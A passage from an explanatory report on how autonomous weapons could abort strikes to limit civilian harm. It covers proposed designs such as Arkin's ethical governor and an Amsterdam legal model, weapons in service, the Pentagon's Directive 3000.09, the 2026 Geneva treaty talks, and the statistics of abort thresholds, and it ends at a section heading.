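Arkin's team ran the prototype in a simulator with an armed drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, as happened in Afghanistan in 2006, and the governor blocked the attack because a constraint protected the site. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy, and the governor selected a weapon and release position to limit damage to nearby civilian objects. These runs showed that the program could apply its constraints and search for a less harmful attack, but they did not test whether it could recognise a cemetery or tell fighters from mourners, because the simulator supplied each object's identity. *Communications of the ACM* reported no known adoption of the governor by the US Defense Department.

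In the bus example, no constraint forbids attacking the vehicle and the mission requires it, so the decision depends on the fourth step. The munition has only one warhead, but it might be able to dive from a direction in which the vehicle shields the bus. If that would reduce the expected deaths to two or fewer, it strikes. Otherwise, as before, it aborts if the chance of twenty passengers is assumed to be one in two and strikes if it is assumed to be one in four.

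### Rules without judgement

Philosophers have objected that a program like the governor enforces rules without making an ethical judgement. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their code restricts what they can consider, and that humans therefore remain responsible for what the weapons do. Arkin considered having machines learn proportionality from examples of human decisions. Zając objects that such a machine would imitate moral reasoning rather than perform it, and he doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could supply a good enough collection of correctly decided cases.

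Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, questions whether machines could follow the rules at all. He names three obstacles: rules differ in kind, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require "global reasoning", in which almost any fact may matter. Whether the bus has passengers, for example, might depend on a curfew, a school holiday or an evacuation order broadcast that morning, and no designer could list every such fact beforehand. Arkin's constraints work best when the relevant facts are few and known, as they were in the simulator.

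The obligating constraints raise a separate problem, because the law of war generally permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. In June 2025, Shany and Shereshevsky warned in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* that programming a weapon to attack every lawful target turns a permission into an order. A soldier may spare an enemy out of compassion, or for no clear reason, and such choices keep the harm of war below what the law allows. Someone who saw the air-defence crew helping passengers off a burning bus might hold fire even if the attack were lawful, but the munition would attack unless a designer had anticipated that case. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that losing this restraint could be justified if the weapons were extremely successful at reducing suffering, and that future machines might be able to show restraint.

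Arkin replies that critics should compare the governor with human soldiers, who sometimes break the law out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He says, in a remark quoted in Gordon Briggs's 2010 slides on *Governing Lethal Behavior*, that a machine does not have to be perfectly ethical. It only has to behave better than people do in the same circumstances. On this view the governor doesn't need moral understanding, because people write the constraints and accept responsibility for them.

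If the aim is to reduce civilian deaths, Arkin's reply is a good answer to the complaint that the governor only imitates judgement, because a program with no grasp of ethics could still make fewer fatal mistakes than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But whether it would is an empirical question, and simulations that give the program the correct identity of every person and object cannot settle it. The reply is also weaker against Schieman's objection, since a machine that cannot apply the rules in unfamiliar situations may well do worse than a soldier in those situations.

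### A formal model of the legal tests

Researchers in Amsterdam have gone furthest in turning the law itself into calculations. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) set out a first version of their model, and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) developed it. The model is based on the targeting cycle, the sequence of assessments that military staff make before, during and after an attack.

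The other designs assess one proposed strike, but this model compares several possible "decisions", each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. The munition beside the bus might compare diving now with waiting five minutes. The model processes the options in two stages.

The first stage prepares the data and may use neural networks, even though people cannot easily inspect how those reach their results. One module sorts through the available information and lists possible attacks. A distinction module then removes any that would be aimed at civilians or other protected people and objects. For each remaining option, the system predicts the possible results and their probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. It then calculates an expected score. For harm, the formula is:

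expected harm = sum over all possible results of (probability of the result × harm in that result)

The second stage applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so investigators can later check why an attack went ahead. Three of the tests compare harm with advantage.

- Choice of target. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I says that when several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. The model rejects an option if another offers the same advantage for less harm.
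- Proportionality. An option is lawful only if expected harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p, where p is a number that marks the boundary of "excessive".
- Harm minimisation. Among the options, the system selects the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

Two further tests remove weapons that treaties forbid and options that fall short of the commander's goals, set as minimum scores. The system ranks the options that pass all five tests by military advantage and chooses the top one. If none pass, it does not attack. It can repeat the process when new information arrives, so a system onboard the weapon could abort an approved attack.

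#### A worked example

Suppose a commander scores the destruction of the air-defence vehicle at 10 points and sets p at 0.2 deaths per point. The munition may then cause up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 expected deaths, the same as the fixed ceiling. Unlike that ceiling, this limit varies with the target's importance. The radar covering the river crossing in the earlier example might score 20 points, which would allow four expected deaths, and the radar whose launchers are wrecked might score 2, which would allow 0.4. However, the munition would need up-to-date information about the crossing and the launchers, because the two radars look the same to its sensors.

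Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the bus is carrying twenty passengers, and the munition expects it to drive off soon. Waiting five minutes would lower the expected deaths, but the air-defence vehicle might also leave, so the expected advantage falls too. With invented figures, the comparison is:

| Option | Expected deaths | Expected advantage | Deaths per point |
|---|---|---|---|
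| Strike now | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Wait five minutes | 0.3 | 7 | 0.04 |

Both options have ratios below 0.2 and so pass the proportionality test. Waiting has the lower ratio, so the munition waits. This is sensible, and none of the three simpler designs would wait without an added instruction to do so.

An expected toll of 1.5 deaths here means a one-in-four chance of six deaths, and a commander who would accept the first description might not accept the second. The model also lets designers leave out unlikely outcomes to save computing time, which can make the forecast too low. If there were a 4 per cent chance that the bus held sixty people and the blast would kill eighteen of them, leaving out that possibility would remove 0.04 × 18 = 0.72 deaths from the forecast.

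Combining the tests can also block an attack for no good reason. Suppose the commander requires an expected advantage of at least 8. Waiting fails because it scores only 7. Striking now also fails, because the minimisation test compares it with every option, including waiting, which has a better ratio. Read literally, the formulas rule out every option, so the munition aborts even though striking now is proportionate and meets the commander's goal. Designers could fix this by removing unacceptable options before looking for the best ratio. In the proportionality formula printed in the 2023 paper, an increase in military advantage can make an attack fail the test. This is presumably a slip, so the formula above follows the 2022 version.

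#### What humans supply and what the model leaves out

Humans supply the value of p, the commander's minimum scores, the list of forbidden weapons and a way of scoring results. For the scoring, Zurek and colleagues suggest either an explicit formula, based for example on the number of soldiers and civilians present, or machine learning from examples that people have labelled with numbers. With machine learning, the people who label the examples influence every strike, perhaps years before it happens. They would have to settle questions on which reasonable commanders differ. Zurek and colleagues mention whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, and whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

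Zurek and colleagues assume that several of the hardest parts of their model could be built, including a module that lists the possible attacks and another that tells lawful targets from unlawful ones. They acknowledge that the second would need sophisticated recognition software. They expect this to become feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but consider it much harder to identify civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. They do not say how to represent the results of an attack, or which weapon could carry the system. They think scoring the options is the main difficulty, and that comparing the scores afterwards is relatively easy. They leave open whether people who only wrote the scoring formula or labelled the data count as controlling the weapon.

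A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of the model. Zurek and colleagues say the verification covered some of the legal tests. Those tests are the easier part of the problem, since they use scores that other modules have to produce.

### The bus under each design

The table compares the four designs, using the same invented figures as above.

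| Design | One-in-two chance of twenty passengers | One-in-four chance of twenty passengers | How far it has been developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort on any sign of civilians | Abort | Abort | Described as a rule by Zając |
| Minimally-just veto | Strike, unless the bus carries a protected symbol or buses are on the list | Same | Onboard veto described; Athena AI built, but it alerts an operator |
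| Ethical governor | Abort, unless a different approach cuts expected deaths to two | Strike | Prototype run in simulation |
| Zurek, Kwik and van Engers model | Wait; abort if waiting is impossible | Wait; strike if waiting is impossible | Described, with an experiment on some of the legal tests |

The two simpler designs produce the same decision in both columns because they ignore how many people may be on the bus. One always protects the passengers, and the other protects them only if someone listed buses. The two more complex designs can distinguish a probably empty bus from a probably full one, but their extra calculations do not improve the estimate of how often buses carry passengers. Waiting can help because once the bus has driven off, the decision no longer depends on who was inside.

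A weapon could also combine these designs by aborting whenever it recognised a protected symbol and applying a casualty limit in all other cases. This would add a safeguard for ambulances that does not depend on a casualty forecast, though the protection of passengers on an ordinary bus would still depend on one.

Arkin has more recently turned from designing the check to assessing whole weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a method for determining a weapon's "legal and ethical readiness", which aims to reduce civilian harm once armed forces deploy the weapon. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, funded some of the research examples in the paper.

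## Which weapons and government rules already work this way?

For decades, armed forces have had weapons that can abort their own attacks, but these weapons run far simpler checks than the ethical governor or the Amsterdam model. They abort when the target disappears, when nothing matches the target profile, or when they reach the limit of their search time or area. There is no public evidence that any weapon in service has aborted an attack because its software forecast too many civilian casualties.

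### Weapons that search a set area

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy munition in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Before launch, the crew loads a search area and a library of radar signals. The Harpy flies to the area and circles until its receiver picks up a matching signal, then dives at the source.

If its target radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy pulls up and resumes its search. If it finds no radar before the end of its flight, it destroys itself. It abandons the dive because it steers by the radar's signal and has nothing to follow once the signal stops. An enemy can therefore save a radar by switching it off. Attackers can often accept this, since a silent radar cannot guide missiles at their aircraft.

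None of this helps bystanders. If the air-defence vehicle beside the bus kept its radar on, a Harpy would strike it, because a radio receiver cannot detect a bus. To protect the passengers, a commander would have had to choose a search area with no road in it.

Sensor-fused munitions search for seconds rather than hours. The French-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that each release two small warheads above a group of vehicles. The gun crew chooses where the shell opens. Each warhead spins as it falls, scans the ground for an armoured vehicle, and fires a slug of metal at the first match. A BONUS warhead can search about three hectares. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

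Because the search is so short, the commander's assumptions are much more likely to still be true when the shell strikes. An offensive is unlikely to end, or a bus to arrive, in the time between firing and impact. However, someone must already know roughly where the target vehicles are.

A binding treaty already favours weapons built in this way. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than 100 states have joined, bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. It exempts a munition that meets five conditions:

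- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic mechanism for destroying itself;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

BONUS and SMArt 155 qualify for the exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose warheads similarly search for targets and self-destruct if they find none, does not qualify because it releases 40 of them, which is too many. The treaty was meant to stop unexploded bomblets from killing civilians for years afterwards, not to control autonomy, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it. Still, it shows that states can write a limit on the number of strikes and a mandatory self-destruct into law, and that manufacturers can build weapons that comply.

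Aircrews can limit Britain's Brimstone missile to a chosen area. They can program it to ignore everything until it reaches that area, search there for armoured vehicles with its own radar, and destroy itself if it finds none. But the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were fought among civilians, and British rules of engagement there required a person to pick out each target. In 2008 the Royal Air Force added a laser-guided mode so that crews could do that instead of relying on limits set in advance.

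### Matching by camera

The SPICE-250, a glide bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, uses a camera instead of a radio receiver or radar. In 2019 Rafael announced that the bomb could recognise targets automatically. According to the company, engineers train the bomb's software on images of the target type before the mission. The pilot chooses a type and assigns a target to each bomb. The bomb flies to the target area, where its software compares the camera images with its training, and homes in on the match, either by itself or with a person involved over a data link.

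A camera that can detect a target vehicle could in principle also detect a civilian bus, so a weapon of this kind has some of the hardware it would need to abort an attack when civilians are present. But Rafael advertised the weapon's ability to identify targets, not bystanders. Software that can tell a missile launcher from a lorry does not estimate how many people are standing behind the vehicle.

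How much a person decides also varies between missions. A pilot who has located one launcher and assigned a bomb to it has selected the target, and the bomb's camera only helps the bomb hit it. If the pilot has chosen only the target type "launcher" and a valley where some may be parked, the bomb selects which one to hit.

### Drones that finish or find a target

Most of the "AI drones" that became common in Ukraine in 2025 automate only the end of an attack. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. An operator picks a target on the video feed, and the software tracks it through the last part of the flight, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the link. According to the ICRC, "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen is not enough to make a weapon autonomous.

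Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is harder to classify. The country's security service, the SBU, smuggled the drones into Russia in lorries. It later said that some of them lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads then went off automatically at the designated target. Planners had evidently chosen the bases and the aircraft types, but it is not clear from the SBU's statement whether any drone chose which bomber to hit.

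The best-documented recent candidate for a drone that finds its own targets is the V2U, a Russian strike drone. In June 2025, when Russian forces were flying it around Sumy, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it could search for and select targets by itself. It carries a small commercial computer with an Nvidia processor and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The hardware would support that ability, but the claim comes from Russia's opponent, and investigators can't tell from a computer in the wreckage how much a crew left to it on a given flight.

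An earlier case in Libya is similarly uncertain. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes reporting that weapons there needed no data link to an operator to attack, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". That establishes how the weapons were programmed, but not whether they ever selected and killed anyone in that mode.

| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What triggers the strike | What ends the attack without a strike |
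|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area and library of radar signals | A matching transmission | The radar goes silent, or the flight ends with no match |
| BONUS and SMArt 155 | Where the shell opens | The sensor signature of an armoured vehicle | No match before the warhead nears the ground |
| Brimstone, radar mode | Search zone | A radar return like that of an armoured vehicle | No match in the zone |
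| SPICE-250 | Target type and vicinity | A matching camera image | A person intervenes; Rafael has said little about what happens without a match |
| Drone with a guidance kit | One particular target | The software keeps its lock | The software loses the target |

### Does anything abort because of civilian harm?

Each abort in the table's last column depends on the target, time or location. Such checks can save civilians, but only those whom the weapon might otherwise mistake for the target. A missile that rejects a school bus because it does not look like a tank protects the passengers, but it will still destroy a real tank parked next to the bus because the tank passes its checks.

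Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system comes closest to an exception. Its computer predicts where an incoming rocket will land, and the system normally holds fire if the rocket is heading for open ground, because the shot is unnecessary. A machine's forecast of harm to civilians therefore helps determine whether a weapon in service fires. But the forecast is of harm from the enemy's rocket to the people Iron Dome defends, not harm from the interceptor to bystanders. The calculation is also much easier than the one in the bus example, because a rocket's path follows from physics and Israel has good maps of its own towns.

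This finding is less certain because armed forces do not publish their weapons' software, and a classified munition could already carry a collateral damage module. The lack of public claims is still some evidence for the finding, because a manufacturer with a working civilian-harm abort would have strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to advertise it, as Rafael did with target recognition. Athena AI, the closest to a product of the designs in the previous section, only warns a person.

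### Where armed forces use these weapons

Militaries have mostly kept autonomous weapons away from civilians instead of giving the weapons a way to estimate civilian harm. According to the ICRC, current autonomous weapons typically attack only missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, and users may put up barriers where civilians might enter. Ships' close-in guns and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks also have a human supervisor who can cancel an attack. These practices effectively set a limit of roughly zero civilian casualties, which people enforce by choosing where to use the weapons.

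Mines are the main exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and civilians suffered terribly. In response, states first required restrictions and precautions, and eventually banned anti-personnel mines completely. The ICRC concludes that rules work best when states adopt them before a weapon is widespread.

The ICRC's reassuring account of human-supervised defensive weapons may already be out of date. It cites a working paper from 2015, before the war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to build drones that survive jamming. The ICRC itself warns that constraints are loosening, citing the rapid spread of AI in targeting, work on swarms, a broader range of targets, and "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions.

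The proposed treaty would turn the cautious part of current practice into law. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, and allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require supervision or, where necessary, a self-destruct mechanism.

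These limits follow from the ICRC's view that a commander must check every possible strike before activation, which is feasible only when few strikes are possible. Under the ICRC's rules, a commander could use the loitering munition against air-defence vehicles in an empty desert. The commander could not launch it near a road used by buses, so a ceiling of two expected deaths would serve no purpose there.

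### What the Pentagon requires

US policy, by contrast, accepts autonomous weapons and regulates how they behave. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government has explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. It has also explained that judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sets limits and then launches the weapon can therefore meet the standard.

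The directive also contains the clearest official statement of the model. Testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition out of radio contact cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

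The example's limits of one hour and one search area fit this rule exactly. A ceiling of two expected deaths could count among the other constraints, but the Pentagon would have to show in testing that the munition recognises when a strike would exceed it. That would be very difficult with a camera that cannot see into a bus, so programme managers would have an obvious reason to leave the ceiling out of the software and control civilian harm through the choice of search area, as Harpy users must.

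Under other provisions, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications may not start selecting targets that no operator has chosen. A drone with a guidance kit would be allowed to finish its attack on the chosen vehicle, but not to look for another. If machine learning alters how a system operates, the Pentagon has to test it again. Users must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

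Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, and it exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior review. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive, report each year until the end of 2029 on autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and disclose waivers.

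The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The memorandum also requires an annual review, according to *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline passed in September, and the government had still not published a new version late that month, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation.

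Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions while keeping their structure, at a time when the Pentagon was pushing AI into weapons without agreement on what "autonomous" means. In any new version, the sentence on terminating an engagement matters most for control through limits. If the Pentagon weakened it, commanders could still set limits, but no US policy would oblige designers to build weapons that stay within them.

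### The Geneva draft

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In December 2025 the group's draft already contained most of the limits in the model. Besides restricting target types, duration, area and number of engagements, the draft would have states confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects" to make civilian harm less likely. It also calls for timely deactivation and/or mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

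Because of that "and/or", a munition without a radio link could comply by destroying itself at the end of the hour, even though nobody can switch it off in time.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Rolling text, December 2025 | ICRC's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | As the commander and operator intend | Limited types; military objects | Limited types; no targeting of people |
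| Time and area | Engagements must stay within both | Limits on both; defined perimeter | Limits on both |
| Number of strikes | Only as one of the "other" constraints | Limited | Limits on scale |
| Civilians nearby | No separate limit in the engagement rule | Minimise the likelihood of harm | Use only where none are present |
| Changes to the system's behaviour | New testing | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Ban if users cannot understand, predict and explain the effects |
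| Ending an attack | Terminate or ask the operator | Deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | Supervision and deactivation; self-destruction where necessary |

Under the draft, states "should" take these measures. The draft used firmer wording for prohibitions, including one on using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. The experts agreed even to that prohibition only provisionally, because they worked on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was.

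The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented observers with changes to the text in January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, described the meeting as showing "cautious optimism". Delegations went through the text again from 2 to 6 March (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). By then they were divided mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough and opposed new binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

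According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch circulated the first draft of a final report on 7 July and a revised draft at the start of the last session. The ICRC urged the experts to adopt the complete set of elements, with some additions, and called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. By early September, more than 70 states had accepted the text as a basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had joined a Brazilian statement to that effect.

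### The last day of the expert talks

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after several safeguards were removed. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletions on the final day, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by 谭. The deleted text required systems to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and humans to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The meeting was closed to civil society observers, and the UN's cameras were off. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

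The newspaper relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's public statement broadly supports the newspaper's account. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

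The words "predictable" and "reliable" were not in the December 2025 draft, so they must have been added during 2026 and then removed in September. Their removal does not make unpredictable weapons lawful. The ICRC argues that existing customary law already forbids a weapon whose effects users cannot limit. In den Bosch also told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. But states lost an explicit engineering standard, which matters more under this model than under the others because the commander can rely only on the weapon's predictability after launch.

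The requirement for human review, however, could have ruled out control through limits set in advance. If it meant that a person must look at each target the machine has found, no munition could have met it while out of contact. On that reading, deleting the requirement kept such control permissible. The deletion also put the American delegation in an odd position, because several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's own directive.

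Just before the adoption, Turkey stated its understanding that paragraph 36D still allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person approved beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey added that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase. This is the most direct endorsement in the Geneva record of limits set in advance, but it is one government's reading. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, also opposes a binding treaty.

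By contrast, the chair's reading of the definition tends to cover more weapons. He recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or its designers' purpose. A bomb like the SPICE-250 could then count as autonomous even if pilots usually stayed involved.

States disagreed about how much they had achieved. Britain warmly welcomed the report. Austria found it well below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) largely agreed with Austria. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement by 128 countries.

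### The November conference

The experts could only make recommendations; the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations.

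Support on that scale counts for little under a consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both halves of that phrase. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours binding rules and presents the outcome as a defeat, though the final wording supports the main point.

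The experts have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Russia maintained that the law of war already governs the technology and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia had said that autonomous weapons have considerable advantages. It had also accepted that human control is important, but insisted that each state should choose the form. That position best suits a military that wants to rely on limits set in advance, because the military would also judge whether its own limits were tight enough.

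Treaty supporters answer that the existing rules were not written for automated targeting. Austria had warned in September that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a clear goal would settle nothing. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. After the conference, it criticised the mandate for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

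The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Switzerland, which presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. It is a step forward in that all the major military powers have agreed to work on a text, but the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, when any one of them can block binding limits.

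## How reliable must the abort decision be, and can tests show it?

None of the rules compared above sets a maximum failure rate for an onboard abort. The Pentagon requires a weapon to stop if it cannot keep within its limits, but no sensor or program works every time. The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how often the weapon encounters situations where it should abort. Commanders can influence how often this happens by choosing where the weapon searches.

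### One threshold, two errors

Abort software would normally calculate a score and abort the strike if the score exceeds a threshold. For the munition beside the bus, the score might be the estimated probability that a strike would breach the limit of two deaths. Suppose a full bus with dark windows scores 10 per cent, and an empty bus with coats on its seats scores 40 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the munition aborts both times and needlessly spares the vehicle beside the empty bus (a false abort). With a threshold of 50 per cent, it strikes both times and kills people on the full bus (a missed abort). With a threshold of 20 per cent, it makes both errors, because it strikes beside the full bus and aborts beside the empty one.

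Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, but better information, for example from a closer pass or a thermal camera, can reduce both.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970 for software that can refuse to answer at a known cost. The same reasoning applies to an abort. If p is the probability of a breach, striking has an average cost of p × (cost of a missed abort), and aborting has an average cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false abort). The munition should abort when striking costs more, which happens when:

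p > cost of a false abort ÷ (cost of a missed abort + cost of a false abort)

If a missed abort is 19 times as bad as a false one, the munition should abort when the probability that an abort is warranted exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If the target is a launcher about to fire on a town, a false abort may be just as bad as a missed one, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Somebody has to decide how bad each error is before launch, without knowing which launcher the munition will find.

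### Software that declines to decide

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines two measures: coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate in those cases. Requiring more confidence lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* describes a 2017 experiment in which an image classifier cut its error rate to 2 per cent by answering for only 60 per cent of the photographs, though the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right label was anywhere among the classifier's five best guesses.

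A munition out of radio contact declines by aborting the attack. Its coverage is the share of attack runs that end in a strike, and its selective risk is the share of strikes that breach a limit. The method works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

### The same check in two places

In an invented example, a force sends munitions on 1,000 attack runs, and in 5 per cent of them a strike would breach the limit on civilian deaths. The abort check catches 90 per cent of these breaches and wrongly aborts 8 per cent of the other runs.

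- Of the 50 runs that would breach the limit, the check stops 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 other runs, it wrongly stops 76 and lets 874 go ahead.
- The munitions therefore make 879 strikes, of which 5 (0.6 per cent) breach the limit.

Now suppose the force sends the same munitions to a busier area, where 30 per cent of runs would breach the limit. The check still catches 90 per cent of breaches, but there are now 300, so it misses 30. It wrongly stops 56 of the other 700 runs. That leaves 674 strikes, of which 30 (4.5 per cent) breach the limit. The software has not changed, but a strike is now almost eight times as likely to be a breach.

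A stricter threshold would help in both places. The table also includes a version that catches 98 per cent of breaches but wrongly aborts 24 per cent of the other runs.

| Check | Runs that would breach the limit | Strikes | Missed aborts | False aborts | Share of strikes that breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 879 | 5 | 76 | 0.6% |
| Original | 30% | 674 | 30 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Stricter | 5% | 723 | 1 | 228 | 0.1% |
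| Stricter | 30% | 538 | 6 | 168 | 1.1% |

Even the stricter check performs worse in the busy area than the original check does in the quiet area. A commander would therefore learn little from a manufacturer's claim that its weapon "catches 90 per cent of breaches" without an estimate of how common breaches are in the area. In the quiet area, the stricter check prevents four missed aborts but causes 152 extra false aborts, and commanders who lose that many attacks may press for a looser setting.

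### Averages can hide disasters

The limit of two expected deaths applies to an average over the possible outcomes of a strike. Suppose the munition finds an air-defence vehicle beside a village hall. There is a 5 per cent chance that a wedding is under way, in which case the strike would kill 30 guests. Otherwise it would hurt nobody. The expected toll is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 deaths, which is below the limit, so the munition strikes. Out of a hundred such strikes, about five would each kill 30 people.

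A commander could instead limit the probability of a bad outcome, for example by allowing at most a 1 per cent chance of killing more than ten civilians. This is a tail limit, after the thin end of a probability distribution. The two kinds of limit give different answers:

| Invented situation | Expected deaths | Chance of more than ten deaths | Average limit of two deaths | Tail limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
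| Hall with a 5% chance of 30 deaths | 1.5 | 5% | Strike | Abort |
| House where three people would certainly die | 3 | 0% | Abort | Strike |
| Road with a 0.5% chance of 30 deaths | 0.15 | 0.5% | Strike | Strike |

A tail limit alone would be a poor replacement because it would permit every strike on a house like the one in the table. A hundred such strikes would kill 300 people, twice the expected toll of a hundred strikes beside the hall. A better approach is to set both limits and have the munition abort if a strike would exceed either.

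*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries quantify rare, severe failures instead of relying on average success rates. For autonomous weapons, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes judging risk by its likelihood, its severity and the quality of the evidence for both. A 5 per cent forecast based on a week of surveillance would then count for more than one based on a regional population table. The paper leaves states and other interested groups to negotiate the tolerable level of risk.

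Small errors in estimating the probability of rare events can reverse the decision. If the chance of a wedding were 7 per cent instead of 5, the expected toll would be 2.1 deaths and the munition should abort. Telling those two probabilities apart would take several hundred observations of similar halls at similar times, and staff forecasts are rarely based on evidence that precise.

### How many trials are enough?

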